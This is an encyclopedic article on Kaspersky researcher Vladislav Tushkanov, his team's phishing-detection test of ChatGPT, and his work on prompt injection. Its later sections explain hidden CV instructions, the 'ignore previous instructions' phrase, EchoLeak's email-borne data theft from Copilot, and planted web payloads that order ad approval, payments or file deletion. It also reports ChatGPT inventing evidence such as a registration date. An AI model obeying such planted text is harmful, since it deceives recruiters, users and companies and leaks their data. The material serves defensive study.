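# Vladislav Tushkanov: Career and Machine Learning Research at Kaspersky

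## Education, career and research group at Kaspersky

Vladislav Tushkanov is a computational linguist who manages a machine learning research group at Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company. The group works on software that detects fraudulent emails and web pages. Since 2023, Tushkanov has also regularly commented for the company on the security of artificial intelligence, especially the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

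Reporters quote Tushkanov partly because his team had results early, publishing its test of ChatGPT as a detector of fraudulent links about five months after the chatbot's launch. They also quote him because Kaspersky's press office supplies the quotations. His words in Manila Bulletin's *Can AI chatbots help fight cyber scams?*, from May 2023, match the company's press release, and Help Net Security's *ChatGPT shows promise in detecting phishing sites* took its quotations from his team's article. A press quotation from Tushkanov is therefore not in itself evidence that a reporter interviewed him. IT-Online later quoted him on scam pages that criminals had produced with AI.

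### Phishing, language models and prompts

Phishing is fraud that imitates a trusted organisation to obtain passwords, other data or money. Typically, the victim receives an email that seems to come from a bank or an employer and follows a link to a page with a copied logo and a login form, which sends whatever the victim types to the fraudster. The email first has to get past automatic filters, and Tushkanov's group works on these filters.

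A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a written input. A neural network is a program that adjusts itself to examples instead of following hand-written rules. An LLM builds its reply one token at a time, each token being a word or a piece of a word. Securelist's *Can ChatGPT detect phishing links?* explains that the model chooses each token partly at random from several candidates, so the same question can get different answers on different days. This is harmless in a chatbot but a nuisance in a security product, which has to either block a page or let it through.

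A prompt is the text that tells an LLM what to do. Securelist's *What is prompt injection?* gives the example of an online shop whose developers write, in ordinary English, that the model is a support bot and should help the shop's customers. The model then answers questions about deliveries and purchases, and the developers can change its behaviour by rewriting the prompt. But a customer's question is also text, so a customer can type a new instruction instead. Such attacks, known as prompt injection, became one of Tushkanov's main subjects.

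### The company

Eugene Kaspersky, Natalya Kaspersky and Alexey De-Monderik founded the company in Moscow in 1997. The Wikipedia article *Kaspersky Lab* reports revenue of 822 million US dollars in 2024 and 5,152 employees in 2023. The company sells antivirus programs to households and monitoring and response services to businesses, and it runs Securelist, a website for its threat research.

That research also helps to sell the products. Kaspersky's *ChatGPT phishing fantasies* (2023), the press release about the link experiment, begins with the finding that ChatGPT raised far too many false alarms and ends with recommendations, the first of which is to use Kaspersky's paid monitoring service. Kaspersky sells dedicated detectors, so it gains if a cheap general chatbot turns out to be a poor substitute for them. That doesn't make the finding wrong, and the team published its prompts and counts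 on Securelist, so anyone with access to the model could have repeated the test on other links.

The commercial interest also varies in strength. Kaspersky's *Indirect prompt injection* (2024), a release about a later study, recommends no Kaspersky product by name and states that complete protection against such attacks is impossible. However, the company sells a course on the subject, taught by Tushkanov, for $960 per person.

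In June 2024 the US Department of Commerce banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States or to US persons. From the end of that September, the company could no longer send updates to its existing American customers. The department argued that the Russian government could influence or direct Kaspersky's operations, which made it too dangerous for the company's software to have deep access to customers' computers. Kaspersky denied that it posed any threat. The ban applies to products and updates and has no bearing on whether the company's published experiments are sound.

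### Career

Tushkanov holds a Master of Arts in Computational Linguistics from the National Research University Higher School of Economics in Moscow, according to the biography that Kaspersky publishes with his course. Computational linguistics is the study of language using programs and statistics. Its practical side, natural language processing, covers tasks such as translation, search and sorting texts by topic or intent. He joined Kaspersky in 2015, according to the same biography, which doesn't include his first job title there or the year of his degree.

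An author page at Kaspersky describes Tushkanov as a data scientist who applies natural language processing to the company's products and processes, and who is interested in technology, human psychology and how they affect each other. The page is undated. It probably reflects an earlier stage of his career, since all his dated titles are more senior, but this is a guess based on its wording.

Tushkanov's earliest dated title is Lead Data Scientist, from the 2 May 2023 release on the ChatGPT experiment. By 13 August 2024, when the release on prompt injection came out, he was Research Development Group Manager in the Machine Learning Technology Research Team. He had the same title on 7 January 2026, when Kaspersky (2026) published its AI predictions for the year with a comment from him.

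His course biography, also undated, gives a slightly different title, Group Manager at the Kaspersky AI Technology Research Center. The Center includes several teams, so both titles may well describe the same job, one by his team and the other by the larger unit, rather than another promotion. The January 2026 release is the latest firm date for any of his titles, and his title at the end of that year is uncertain.

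Patents and academic papers are harder to attribute to Tushkanov. Kaspersky (2024), the company's overview of its AI work, links to patents on detecting fake websites and spam, and to a paper on neural networks for spam detection. These are all close to his field, but the overview credits them to the company and names no individual inventors or authors, so it doesn't show that he contributed to them. The work that the press connects with him consists of Securelist studies, which are written for security practitioners and published on his employer's own site.

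### The AI Technology Research Center

Each department at Kaspersky used to handle machine learning for the threats it dealt with. Malware (malicious software) analysts, for example, trained the models for malware. As the number of machine learning tasks grew, the company moved its specialists into a separate unit, the AI Technology Research Center, which it presented publicly in the September 2024 overview. The Center brings together data scientists, machine learning engineers, threat experts and the people who run the computing infrastructure. It is one of five "expertise centers" at Kaspersky; the others are responsible for tracking advanced attackers, general threat research, security services and industrial systems.

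Three main teams make up the Center:

- The Detection Methods Analysis Group develops algorithms that recognise malware.
- Technology Research looks further ahead. It works on fault prediction for industrial equipment and on neuromorphic computing, an approach that borrows from the way biological neurons fire, and it offers services for securing other organisations' AI systems.
- MLTech runs the infrastructure on which the company trains its models, builds the detectors for phishing and spam, and puts AI, including LLMs, into the company's products for business customers.

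Tushkanov most likely belongs to MLTech. The overview does not mention him, but "MLTech" looks like a contraction of the Machine Learning Technology Research Team in his 2024 job title, and his team's publications are about phishing and spam. However, according to his biography, he and his team have also worked on malware, which the overview assigns mainly to the Detection Methods Analysis Group. His listed research interests also include adversarial machine learning, the search for vulnerabilities in AI-enabled applications, although Technology Research handles the Center's AI security services. Kaspersky notes that its AI expertise is not confined to the three teams. The boundaries between them are evidently loose, so the overview is not enough to credit his group with any particular product.

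Most of the detectors use either supervised or unsupervised learning, which a 2025 Kaspersky brochure explains. In supervised learning, engineers train a program on examples with known answers, such as a large number of web pages that analysts have already sorted into phishing and harmless, until its answers match theirs. The program can then classify new pages, and it is good at finding more of what people have already identified. In unsupervised learning, the program works without known answers. It builds a profile of normal behaviour on a network or machine and raises an alert when something departs from it. This method can catch new threats, but it also flags unusual activity that is harmless.

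The Center uses several models to detect malware. One neural network assesses a program file by its fixed features before it runs. Others monitor programs as they run, which helps detect files that look harmless beforehand. Decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions derived from data, generate detection rules for customers' devices. Another model recognises fake websites used for phishing, and a neural network called DeepQuarantine selects suspected spam emails for quarantine.

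Another system, the "Auto-Analyst", filters security alerts before they reach human analysts. Large companies employ or hire a security operations centre, a team that reads the alerts from their networks, most of which are false alarms. Kaspersky's monitoring team and the AI research center trained the Auto-Analyst on past alerts and the verdicts human analysts had reached on them, and it closes the alerts it can confidently identify as false. Kaspersky says it closed more than 100,000 alerts without human intervention in 2023. The overview does not report how many real attacks the system closed by mistake, so this figure shows how much labour it saved but not how accurate it was.

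LLMs became part of this work later. By September 2024, Kaspersky had an internal service similar to ChatGPT that employees in all departments could use. Its engineers also tried out new products on the service. One of these, a tool that summarises published reports about a given threat, had not yet been released. The 2025 brochure lists AI-written threat summaries among Kaspersky's released tools.

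### What a linguist contributes

Tushkanov's degree in linguistics is relevant to his work in computer security, as a link that his team used as its opening example in 2023 shows. The address led to a login page and contained the words "Office365", "0fflce3.6.5" and "live". A hurried reader takes these to mean Microsoft's office software and perhaps one of its login services, and starts to type a password.

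The domain, near the beginning of an address, shows who controls a site. Here it was a meaningless string starting with "caseld", with no connection to Microsoft. The site's owner chooses everything after the domain and can put any company's name there. A filter that only searches for "Office365" is therefore of little use, because the name appears in both genuine and fake links. The filter needs to check the name against the domain, which requires knowing that Office 365 is a Microsoft product and which domains Microsoft uses.

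The spelling "0fflce" also replaces the letter O with a zero and the i with a lower-case L, so a program that looks for the exact word "office" will miss it. The usual remedy is to count the single-character changes (substitutions, insertions or deletions) needed to turn one word into the other, which is called the edit distance. The distance between "office" and "0fflce" is two, but so is the distance between "office" and "suffice", which readers wouldn't confuse. A better measure has to take account of how people read, and treat a zero as almost the same as an O because they look alike. How readers recognise words and which distortions they miss are more basically questions about language than about security.

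Emails pose the same problem on a larger scale. Fraudsters can word the threat that an account is about to close in hundreds of ways, so a list of forbidden sentences will always be out of date. Natural language processing can help by converting each sentence into a series of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences that have similar meanings. A filter can then respond to a message's purpose, even if the exact words are new.

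The team's rule of thumb was that machine learning suits tasks a person can do instantly, almost without thinking. An analyst recognises the Office link as a fake in a split second, but teaching a program to do so takes a great deal of work, because somebody has to gather examples, choose features, test the detector and deliver it to customers. An LLM has already learned brand names, common misspellings and a fair amount about fraud from its training text, and it can be instructed in plain English. In 2023 Tushkanov's team, which built such detectors itself, tested ChatGPT on several thousand links to find out whether all that work was still necessary.

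## Testing ChatGPT as a phishing detector

According to its article on Securelist, Tushkanov's team tested ChatGPT mainly to find out how much the model had learned about phishing from its training text and whether that could help a human analyst. The team did not expect ChatGPT to replace its detectors. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, had warned that its newer model, GPT-4, had significant limitations in security work because it made things up and could process only a limited amount of text at once. The team assumed that the cheaper model it was testing would be worse.

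The team chose web addresses over whole pages partly because addresses are short enough to fit easily within the roughly 4,000 tokens that the model behind ChatGPT could take in. The median page that Koide, Fukushi and colleagues (2023) collected for a similar test, *Detecting Phishing Sites Using ChatGPT*, was about 30,000 tokens long. Addresses are also text, which LLMs handle well, and judging them takes some knowledge of brands.

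### The first prompt

The team sent its links to GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers told the model it was "CyberGPT", a cybersecurity guru, and asked whether each link led to a phishing site. The answer had to follow a fixed format that a program could read, starting with a yes or no and including a detailed explanation and the company that the link might be imitating. Because an LLM writes its answer in order, the explanation could only justify the verdict, not influence it.

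Kaspersky's own detection systems supplied the phishing links, and the team added a few thousand safe ones. Collecting about 6,000 verdicts took two nights. Under 0.5% of the answers were unusable, some because the model replied that it could not browse the internet. The final set had 2,322 phishing links and 2,943 safe ones, several hundred short of 6,000. The article doesn't explain the gap or where the safe links came from. Because Kaspersky's systems had picked the phishing links, the test measured how often ChatGPT's verdicts matched Kaspersky's, and it left out any phishing links those systems had missed.

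ChatGPT flagged 87.2% of the phishing links, which is its detection rate. It also wrongly flagged 684 of the safe links, a false positive rate of 23.2%.

### A milder question

The team suspected that the wording of its prompt had made the model too likely to flag links. For a second attempt, it dropped the guru role, described the model as a helpful internet security assistant and asked whether the link was safe to visit. It no longer asked for a target company, because that would have revealed that the task was about phishing.

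The second prompt raised the detection rate to 93.8%, but it also raised the false positive rate to 64.3%. The model caught roughly 150 more phishing links, but it also flagged 1,210 of the 2,259 safe links that had passed under the first prompt. Only two safe links that had been flagged before now passed. The team guessed that this happened because "safe" is a vaguer idea than "phishing". That may be right, but the two prompts also gave the model different roles and asked for different answers, so the experiment can't show which change caused the extra false positives.

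The second prompt also asked for a confidence between 0 and 1. A conventional detector gives every link a score, and its operators set the threshold for blocking. If there are too many false alarms, they raise the threshold and accept a few more missed phishing links. A yes-or-no answer gives them no threshold to adjust, and the team hoped that the confidence figure would provide one. The model mostly answered with round numbers such as 0.9, and the second prompt did not outperform the first at any threshold.

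Another problem was that an LLM's answers are partly random. The team put 200 links, half of them safe, through the same simplified prompt twice, and nine verdicts (4.5%) changed, seven of them on safe links. Developers can remove most of this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but the team thought this usually made the output worse. However, Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, found that higher temperatures made LLMs worse at naming the brand that a phishing page imitates, and they recommended zero.

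### False alarms among ordinary links

In the team's test set, about three in four of the links ChatGPT flagged using the first prompt were phishing. A larger share of its alarms would be false in ordinary traffic, where almost no links are phishing, compared with nearly half in the test set.

If a company checked 10,000 links and 100 of them were phishing, the first prompt would catch about 87 of these but also flag about 2,297 of the 9,900 safe links (23.2%). Fewer than 4% of the roughly 2,384 alarms would be correct, and anyone who had to read them would soon stop. With the second prompt, about 1.5% of alarms would be correct.

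For comparison, the Kaspersky team pointed to *URLNet* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2018), a specialised detector that uses a neural network trained on up to five million labelled addresses. One part of the network examines short runs of characters and another whole words, so it can learn from both odd spellings and suspicious combinations of words. The team put its performance at about 85% detection with 0.4% false positives. On the same 10,000 links, such a detector would catch 85 phishing links and wrongly flag about 40 safe ones, so about 68% of its alarms would be correct. It would miss two more phishing links than ChatGPT but raise over 2,200 fewer false alarms.

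The comparison is loose, because URLNet's developers tested it on different links and on all kinds of malicious addresses, not just phishing. But the gap in false positives is more than fiftyfold, so these differences would hardly change the conclusion.

The assumption that one link in a hundred is phishing is also generous. Maneriker, Stokes and colleagues (2021), in *URLTran*, used data from Microsoft's browsers, in which roughly one address in 50,000 was phishing. At that rate, ChatGPT with the first prompt would raise about 11,600 false alarms for every phishing link, and even a detector with 0.4% false positives would raise 200. This is why Maneriker and colleagues judged their detector at a false positive rate of 0.01%, where it still caught 86.8% of phishing addresses.

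### Good guesses and invented evidence

ChatGPT did better at working out whom a link was imitating. It named a company for more than half of the links, although not every phishing address contains a clue to one. It recognised a misspelling of steamcommunity.com, a site for video game players, and took "BOfA" in the middle of another address to mean Bank of America. The companies it named ranged from Facebook and Amazon to banks in Australia and Russia. The article does not include a count of how many names were correct. The model also made some odd mistakes, such as taking "3.6.5" in the fake Office link for a suspiciously old version number instead of 365.

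The explanations were less reliable. The model was given only the address, yet one explanation included a domain registration date of 14 October 2020, as if from a lookup in WHOIS, the public register of domain owners. Others described one page's layout as inconsistent with eBay's real site and called another site's security certificate invalid, though the model had access to neither the page nor the certificate. One faulted a link for using "http" instead of the more secure "https", although the link began with "https". These are hallucinations, confident statements by an LLM that are false or have no basis in its input.

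An invented registration date is arguably worse for an analyst than no explanation, because analysts look for recent registrations as evidence and the wording doesn't show that the date was never checked.

Reading thousands of explanations would have taken too long, so the team split them into sentences and used a program to group those with similar meanings. One group consisted of remarks about certificates and "https", which were usually hallucinations. Others described tricks that phishers really use, such as putting a company's name in an address on an unrelated domain, or hosting pages on free services that give anyone a web address. The model had evidently learned a good deal about phishing, but it couldn't reliably separate this knowledge from its hallucinations.

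### An intern, and two headlines

Tushkanov's team compared ChatGPT to an intern: "it is good, but never leave it without supervision". It could highlight the suspicious parts of a link for an analyst and suggest the likely target. Its verdicts could also serve as rough labels for training a conventional detector, where some errors are acceptable. But ChatGPT failed as a standalone detector, and Kaspersky said in a press release that its false positive rate was too high for any production use.

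The team acknowledged that it had used an older model than GPT-4, shown it no page content and spent little effort on the prompts. Changing these things might have improved the figures, but the team thought it would also have meant giving up the hope of an AI that simply works when asked. The team also named prompt injection as a risk for anyone who built a detector on an LLM.

Reporters drew opposite conclusions from the same numbers. Help Net Security's headline was about ChatGPT's promise, while the Philippine Daily Inquirer's was *ChatGPT rates poorly in spotting phishing tries*. Part of the difference is that Help Net Security also covered the test by Koide and colleagues, which had gone much better. The Inquirer relied on Kaspersky's release, which praised ChatGPT for naming the brands that phishers imitate, but the newspaper misreported this as impressive results in tagging attacks.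 The release also contained an error. According to the Securelist article, one of the model's odder explanations treated a domain's registration in Korea as a red flag, but the release mistakenly gave the country as North Korea.

### Later measurements

The 2023 figures are now out of date. Koide and colleagues, who worked at NTT Security Japan, soon tried most of what the Kaspersky team had left out. They gave the model each page's address, code and visible text, and asked it to look for signs of manipulation and identify the brand before reaching a conclusion. GPT-4 then caught 984 of 1,000 phishing sites and wrongly flagged 17 of 1,000 legitimate ones. With only the address and a simpler prompt, it caught 755, slightly fewer than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 therefore needed the page content or the better prompt, and probably both, to perform well.

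Their results also cast doubt on how far Kaspersky's 23.2% false positive rate applies to other links. Given only the addresses, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 11 of their 1,000 legitimate sites. The most likely reason is that most of these sites came from a list of the web's 2,000 most popular domains, which a model trained on much of the internet can recognize. Kaspersky's safe links may well have been longer and more obscure, and its prompts were different, which also affects the false positive rate.

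*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) is the closest to a repeat of Kaspersky's experiment with newer models. Hasan and BusiReddyGari gave three commercial LLMs 5,000 phishing and 5,000 legitimate URLs, with a short prompt and no page content. Ji and Kim instead supplied the URL, the page's code and a screenshot, and tested 19,131 phishing sites but only 243 legitimate ones.

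| Test | Model | Input | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, first prompt | GPT-3.5 | Address | 87.2% | 23.2% |
| Koide and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Address | 77.5% | 1.1% |
| Koide and colleagues | GPT-4 | Address and page | 98.4% | 1.7% |
| Hasan and BusiReddyGari | GPT-4o | Address | 82.7% | 7.7% |
| Hasan and BusiReddyGari | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Address | 87.8% | 12.7% |
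| Hasan and BusiReddyGari | Grok 3 Beta | Address | 81.0% | 2.6% |
| Ji and Kim | GPT-4.1 | Address and page | 93.9% | 2.9% |
| Ji and Kim | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Address and page | 90.5% | 6.2% |

The rows come from different collections of links, so small differences between them mean little. Ji and Kim's 2.9% represents seven harmless sites wrongly flagged as phishing, and GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" for another 22% of the harmless sites. Still, the false positive rates in both newer studies are well below Kaspersky's, while detection rates from the address alone have barely changed. Adding six worked examples to the prompt raised Grok's detection rate to 95%, but its false positive rate also rose, to about 7%.

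These rates remain too high for a filter that works alone. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also tested the three models on sets of 1,000 links with only ten phishing links in each, the same proportion as in the example above. Between 7% and 28% of the links flagged as phishing were in fact phishing links, depending on the model and the set. This is clearly better than 4% but far below 68%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the figures probably understate what an LLM could do at the end of 2026.

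LLMs still raise false alarms in related tasks. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), published in October, tested LLMs on malicious text that attackers send to websites, for example to access their databases. The models generally caught most attacks but wrongly flagged 28% to 40% of harmless inputs. Burp, a conventional security scanner, flagged none of the harmless inputs, while another scanner, ZAP, flagged about 75%.

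Specialised detectors also have weaknesses. Chen, Kafai and colleagues (2026) found in *MemoPhishAgent* that URLTran did very well on an older collection of links but caught only 80% of the phishing links they gathered from social media. Many of these used link shorteners or were hosted on reputable platforms such as Google Sites, where the address doesn't show that a page is malicious.

Their own system is an LLM-based agent that can open the page, inspect a screenshot, follow links and search the web, and it keeps a record of past investigations. It caught 91% of the phishing links from social media, and 93% of the links it flagged were phishing. An LLM given the page's text and a screenshot in a single prompt caught 71%. Amazon, where several of the researchers work, uses the agent on about 60,000 high-risk links a week, but an outside service still checks the links it flags.

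## Prompt injection: the web survey, the talks and the course

A phishing detector that opens web pages reads text written by the phisher, which can include instructions meant for the detector. Since Tushkanov's team noted this risk in 2023, his public work on it has included a survey of the web, two webinars and a training course.

In direct prompt injection, the user types an instruction that the application's operator didn't intend. Securelist mentions users who talked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell them a vehicle for one dollar, a deal the dealership didn't honour. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in a web page, email or document that the LLM reads while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) was an early description of this version, written when most people assumed that only the user could give a model instructions.

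A jailbreak is an input that gets an LLM to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection instead breaks the rules of whoever runs the application. An attacker sometimes needs both, for example when the model would normally refuse the injected instruction. An injection alone is enough to get a model to praise a job applicant, because that request is harmless in itself.

### From a CV to the model

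Suppose a company's developers prompt an LLM to summarise job applications for a recruiter and describe each candidate fairly. One applicant adds a line at the bottom of the CV, in white text on the white page, telling any AI that reads it to recommend the applicant warmly.

A recruiter who opens the file sees nothing unusual. But the company's software extracts the text without its colour or size, so the white line looks the same as the applicant's job history. The software then adds this text to the developers' prompt and sends the result to the model as one sequence of tokens.

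This last step creates the vulnerability. A well-written conventional program keeps its commands separate from the data it processes, so nothing in a CV can change what the program does. Kaspersky's *New types of attacks on AI-powered assistants and chatbots* (2025) explains that an LLM receives both through the same channel and can tell them apart only by context. The hidden line reads like an instruction, and the model is trained to follow instructions, though it may ignore this one. If it complies, the recruiter gets a glowing summary and cannot tell where the praise came from.

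The applicants Securelist found asked for either a flattering description or a higher score and a place in the next round. The second request matters more where the software rejects candidates automatically, because a recruiter may never see the rejected CVs.

### The 2024 survey

In August 2024, Securelist published a survey of whether people were using indirect prompt injection in the real world, and for what purposes. Tushkanov was the study's spokesman. Kaspersky quoted him in its press release, and he discussed the findings in *Users Are Manipulating AI by Posting Special Phrases on Websites* (2024), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. His authorship of the Securelist article is unconfirmed.

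The researchers looked for phrases that injections commonly contain, such as "ignore previous instructions". They searched the web with Google, DuckDuckGo and Mojeek, and also searched some individual websites and Kaspersky's own collections of scam pages and emails. Just under a thousand pages contained the wording. The researchers sorted the ones they considered real injections into four groups, but didn't publish how many there were in total or in each group.

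The first group came from recruitment and included not only the job seekers but also clients on freelance sites who were tired of automated bids. One client told any AI answering their advertisement to reply like a pirate, which would expose the bot.

Advertisers used prompt injections to make search chatbots favor their products. The home page of one popular data-processing tool contained an instruction in its source code to recommend the product "passionately". A person looking for such a tool might then get a biased answer from a chatbot without seeing the page.

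Others were protesting against AI. A Brazilian artist's website forbade AI systems to use its content and told them to translate every other sentence into French. These protesters generally left their texts in plain view, so Securelist assumed they were really addressing human visitors.

The last use was as an insult. People on X and Telegram replied to suspected bots by telling them to ignore their instructions and, for example, write a poem about tangerines. The phrase became a meme in the summer of 2024, and some people apparently began using it against human opponents in political arguments.

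Securelist found no scam page or spam email that used prompt injection for a malicious purpose. One protest text told AI systems to delete every file on the computer, but Securelist took it as a joke because it seemed naive to imagine that anyone would give an LLM both internet access and full control of a machine. The finding also depends on a narrow meaning of "malicious" that excludes hidden lines in CVs meant to deceive employers and hidden advertisements that deceive people who ask a chatbot for advice.

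Kaspersky's press release announced "a growing trend", but the survey couldn't show growth because the researchers had counted pages only once. The article's only figures over time showed how often people searched Google for the term.

### What a phrase search misses

Securelist acknowledged that the survey had left out disguised wording and instructions placed in images, because both are hard to detect. The survey was also limited because the listed phrases are all in English and a search engine can't find a CV that an applicant sends straight to an employer.

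These gaps matter most for the finding that nobody was using injections maliciously. A thief has good reason to avoid the phrase that protesters and pranksters want people to recognise, because any filter can look for it. The survey was therefore good evidence of what people were doing openly, but much weaker evidence about criminals.

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software could extract but a person couldn't see, rather than for set phrases. One detector looked for tiny letters and text colours close to the background, then had an LLM judge whether the text was hidden deliberately. The other compared an image of each page with the text extracted from it.

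About 1% of the CVs contained hidden material. More than 90% of this material had no explicit instructions, only content such as invisible lists of skills or invented experience, which a search for "ignore previous instructions" would miss. Whether this counts as prompt injection is debatable, since a false list of skills gives the model bad data but no instructions. If only instructions count, the share falls to at most about one CV in a thousand. Applicants reportedly used similar tricks before LLMs, such as adding a prestigious school in invisible type.

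Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 set phrases. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Only 43% of the matches were real injections. The rest came from sources such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, and Securelist's thousand pages probably included many of these too.

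Khodayari and colleagues found purposes much like those in the 2024 survey: protecting content, exposing bots and promoting somebody's reputation. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display. They also tested the injections in 5,200 trials on 13 models. The injections worked in at most 8% of cases when smaller models were given the page as plain text, and in around 1% or less when the input preserved the page's structure.

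### "Largely theoretical"

By the time of the survey, researchers had shown that indirect injection could be used to steal data from email. Securelist still described the more serious threats as "largely theoretical due to the limited capabilities of existing LLM systems". Tushkanov told Sputnik the same about phishing and data theft, but added that attackers were actively interested in neural networks.

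Five months later, in January 2025, the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw it had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email with instructions for Copilot mixed into ordinary-looking text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that the email seemed to answer, Copilot could read the email, follow the instructions and pass confidential information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

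Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft finished its fix in May and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said no attacker had obtained sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

EchoLeak was therefore a serious flaw in a widely sold product, but no data is known to have been stolen through it. Although this is consistent with Securelist's observation that nobody had found malicious attacks, the flaw undermines the explanation for this, because Copilot was already capable enough to be dangerous. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about LLMs, noted that similar data-stealing attacks had already turned up in a dozen products. According to Willison, the danger arises whenever a system can read private data, is exposed to an attacker's text and can send information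 out.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later published evidence of attempts on live websites. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* dates the report to 3 March 2026. The main case was a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The page contained hidden instructions telling any AI system that reviewed advertisements to approve it, and one page contained 24 separate attempts. Other websites contained instructions for AI systems to send $5,000 to a PayPal account or to recommend a site impersonating a betting company.

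Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad checker in actual use. The most common aim in its data, at 28.6%, was to make an AI produce irrelevant output, such as, in one case, the word "cabbage" printed five million times.

Google also searched a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month for known phrases, and had an LLM and human reviewers check the results. It found mostly pranks, self-promotion, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at data theft were crude. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google's post doesn't give the counts, so the increase may amount to only a few pages.

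Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* added ten cases, some of them attempts at financial fraud. It came out in the same week as Google's post, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint looked for much the same phrases as Kaspersky had in 2024, so it too would have missed better-disguised attacks.

Part of the apparent change since 2024 comes from different labels. Data destruction was the second most common aim Unit 42 found, at 14.2%, and one of Unit 42's examples is the same kind of file-deleting command that Securelist had dismissed as a joke. Unit 42 rates an injection by the harm it would do if it worked, so it classed this one as critical. Google put similar commands in its malicious category but thought they were unlikely to succeed.

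The fraud attempts are a change, because Securelist's earlier search of Kaspersky's scam collections had found none. "Largely theoretical" was a fair summary of the known attacks in August 2024. By early 2026 criminals were clearly attempting fraud, although neither Google nor Unit 42 reported a confirmed victim.

### The webinars

Tushkanov gave an hour-long webinar, *Unreliable AI*, on 11 June 2025, the day Aim Labs published EchoLeak. He argued that LLMs, like any other machine learning system, are inherently unreliable because they are probabilistic algorithms, and that this one problem underlies jailbreaks, indirect injections and their other weaknesses. He then covered ways of building safer applications with LLMs.

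The argument fits Tushkanov's work on spam and phishing filters, where engineers expect some errors and plan for them. He was in effect asking the developers of LLM applications to do the same, because training on examples makes a good answer more likely but never certain. If a model resists an injection 99 times out of 100, an attacker who can send a few hundred emails will probably get through.

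Unreliability only partly explains the risk. An email can trick an LLM-based assistant into forwarding the rest of the inbox because commands and data reach the assistant through one channel, which Kaspersky's blog described in September 2025 as the fundamental problem. (The post isn't attributed to Tushkanov.) A conventional spam filter is also probabilistic, but the worst a deceptive email can do is get the wrong score. Removing the randomness from an LLM wouldn't help, since a model that always gives the same answer could follow the hidden line in a CV every time.

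In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested CV screening with artificial CVs that concealed instructions in nine ways. Keeping the model's own instructions separate from the CV text stopped every attack, while a full set of filters without this separation let 16.7% succeed. This was a single researcher's benchmark, and real attackers may use methods it didn't cover. Still, it suggests that the shared channel for instructions and data better explains why injection works at all. Tushkanov's point explains why training and filtering don't stop it completely.

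Google's security team also no longer expects a final fix. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) objects to the term "prompt injection" because it suggests one simple vulnerability. The essay describes attacks that go through several stages, from first access to spreading into other systems. These attacks may still have a single underlying cause, but defenders could stop them at more than one stage.

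Tushkanov's other webinar, *AI Agents vs. Prompt Injections*, was about LLM-based systems that can take actions such as browsing, sending email or running programs. It probably dates from autumn 2025, since its undated announcement calls his course newly released. Tushkanov was to discuss recent cases, including EchoLeak, and build a small agent to show how the attacks work. According to the announcement, these cases "led to significant privacy breaches", which is too strong for EchoLeak if Microsoft's statement is correct. Still, data theft by injection had gone from a theoretical threat to one of his teaching examples in little more than a year.

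### The course and its defences

Kaspersky (2025) announced the course, Large Language Models Security, on 16 September. It includes 20 videos by Tushkanov, quizzes and up to 100 hours in an online laboratory. Students have six months to finish it. Kaspersky rates the course as intermediate, although its intended audience includes beginners in AI security testing as well as developers and consultants.

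The first of the three modules covers attacks. Besides jailbreaks and injections, students learn about prompt extraction, which reveals an operator's confidential prompt; token smuggling, which disguises forbidden words so that filters miss them; and sponge attacks, which make a model waste computing power. The third module covers real cases and methods for assessing an application's security.

The second module, on defences, has four levels, which Kaspersky's *Large language models security*, the course programme, lists along with the exercises. Applied to the CV example, they work roughly as follows:

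- At the model level, developers train the LLM to refuse harmful requests, or try to make it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. A company that screens CVs with somebody else's model mostly has to rely on the maker for this.
- At the prompt level, the company makes it clearer to the model which text is the CV. It can put markers around the document, or repeat its own instructions after it, which is known as sandwich prompting.
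- At the system level, other software checks what goes into the model and what comes out. A second LLM can look for injections, for example. Another test measures perplexity, or how hard a text is for a language model to predict, because some computer-generated attacks look like gibberish.
- The programme doesn't spell out the service level. Going by the name, it probably covers protections around the whole application, such as limits on use and monitoring.

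Filters are the least dependable part of this defence. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack of that name got past Microsoft's dedicated injection detector and several other safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that general-purpose detectors did poorly on CVs, because one hidden line is easy to miss in a long document. Securelist had recommended one such detector, Prompt Guard, in 2024, but only as a partial safeguard.

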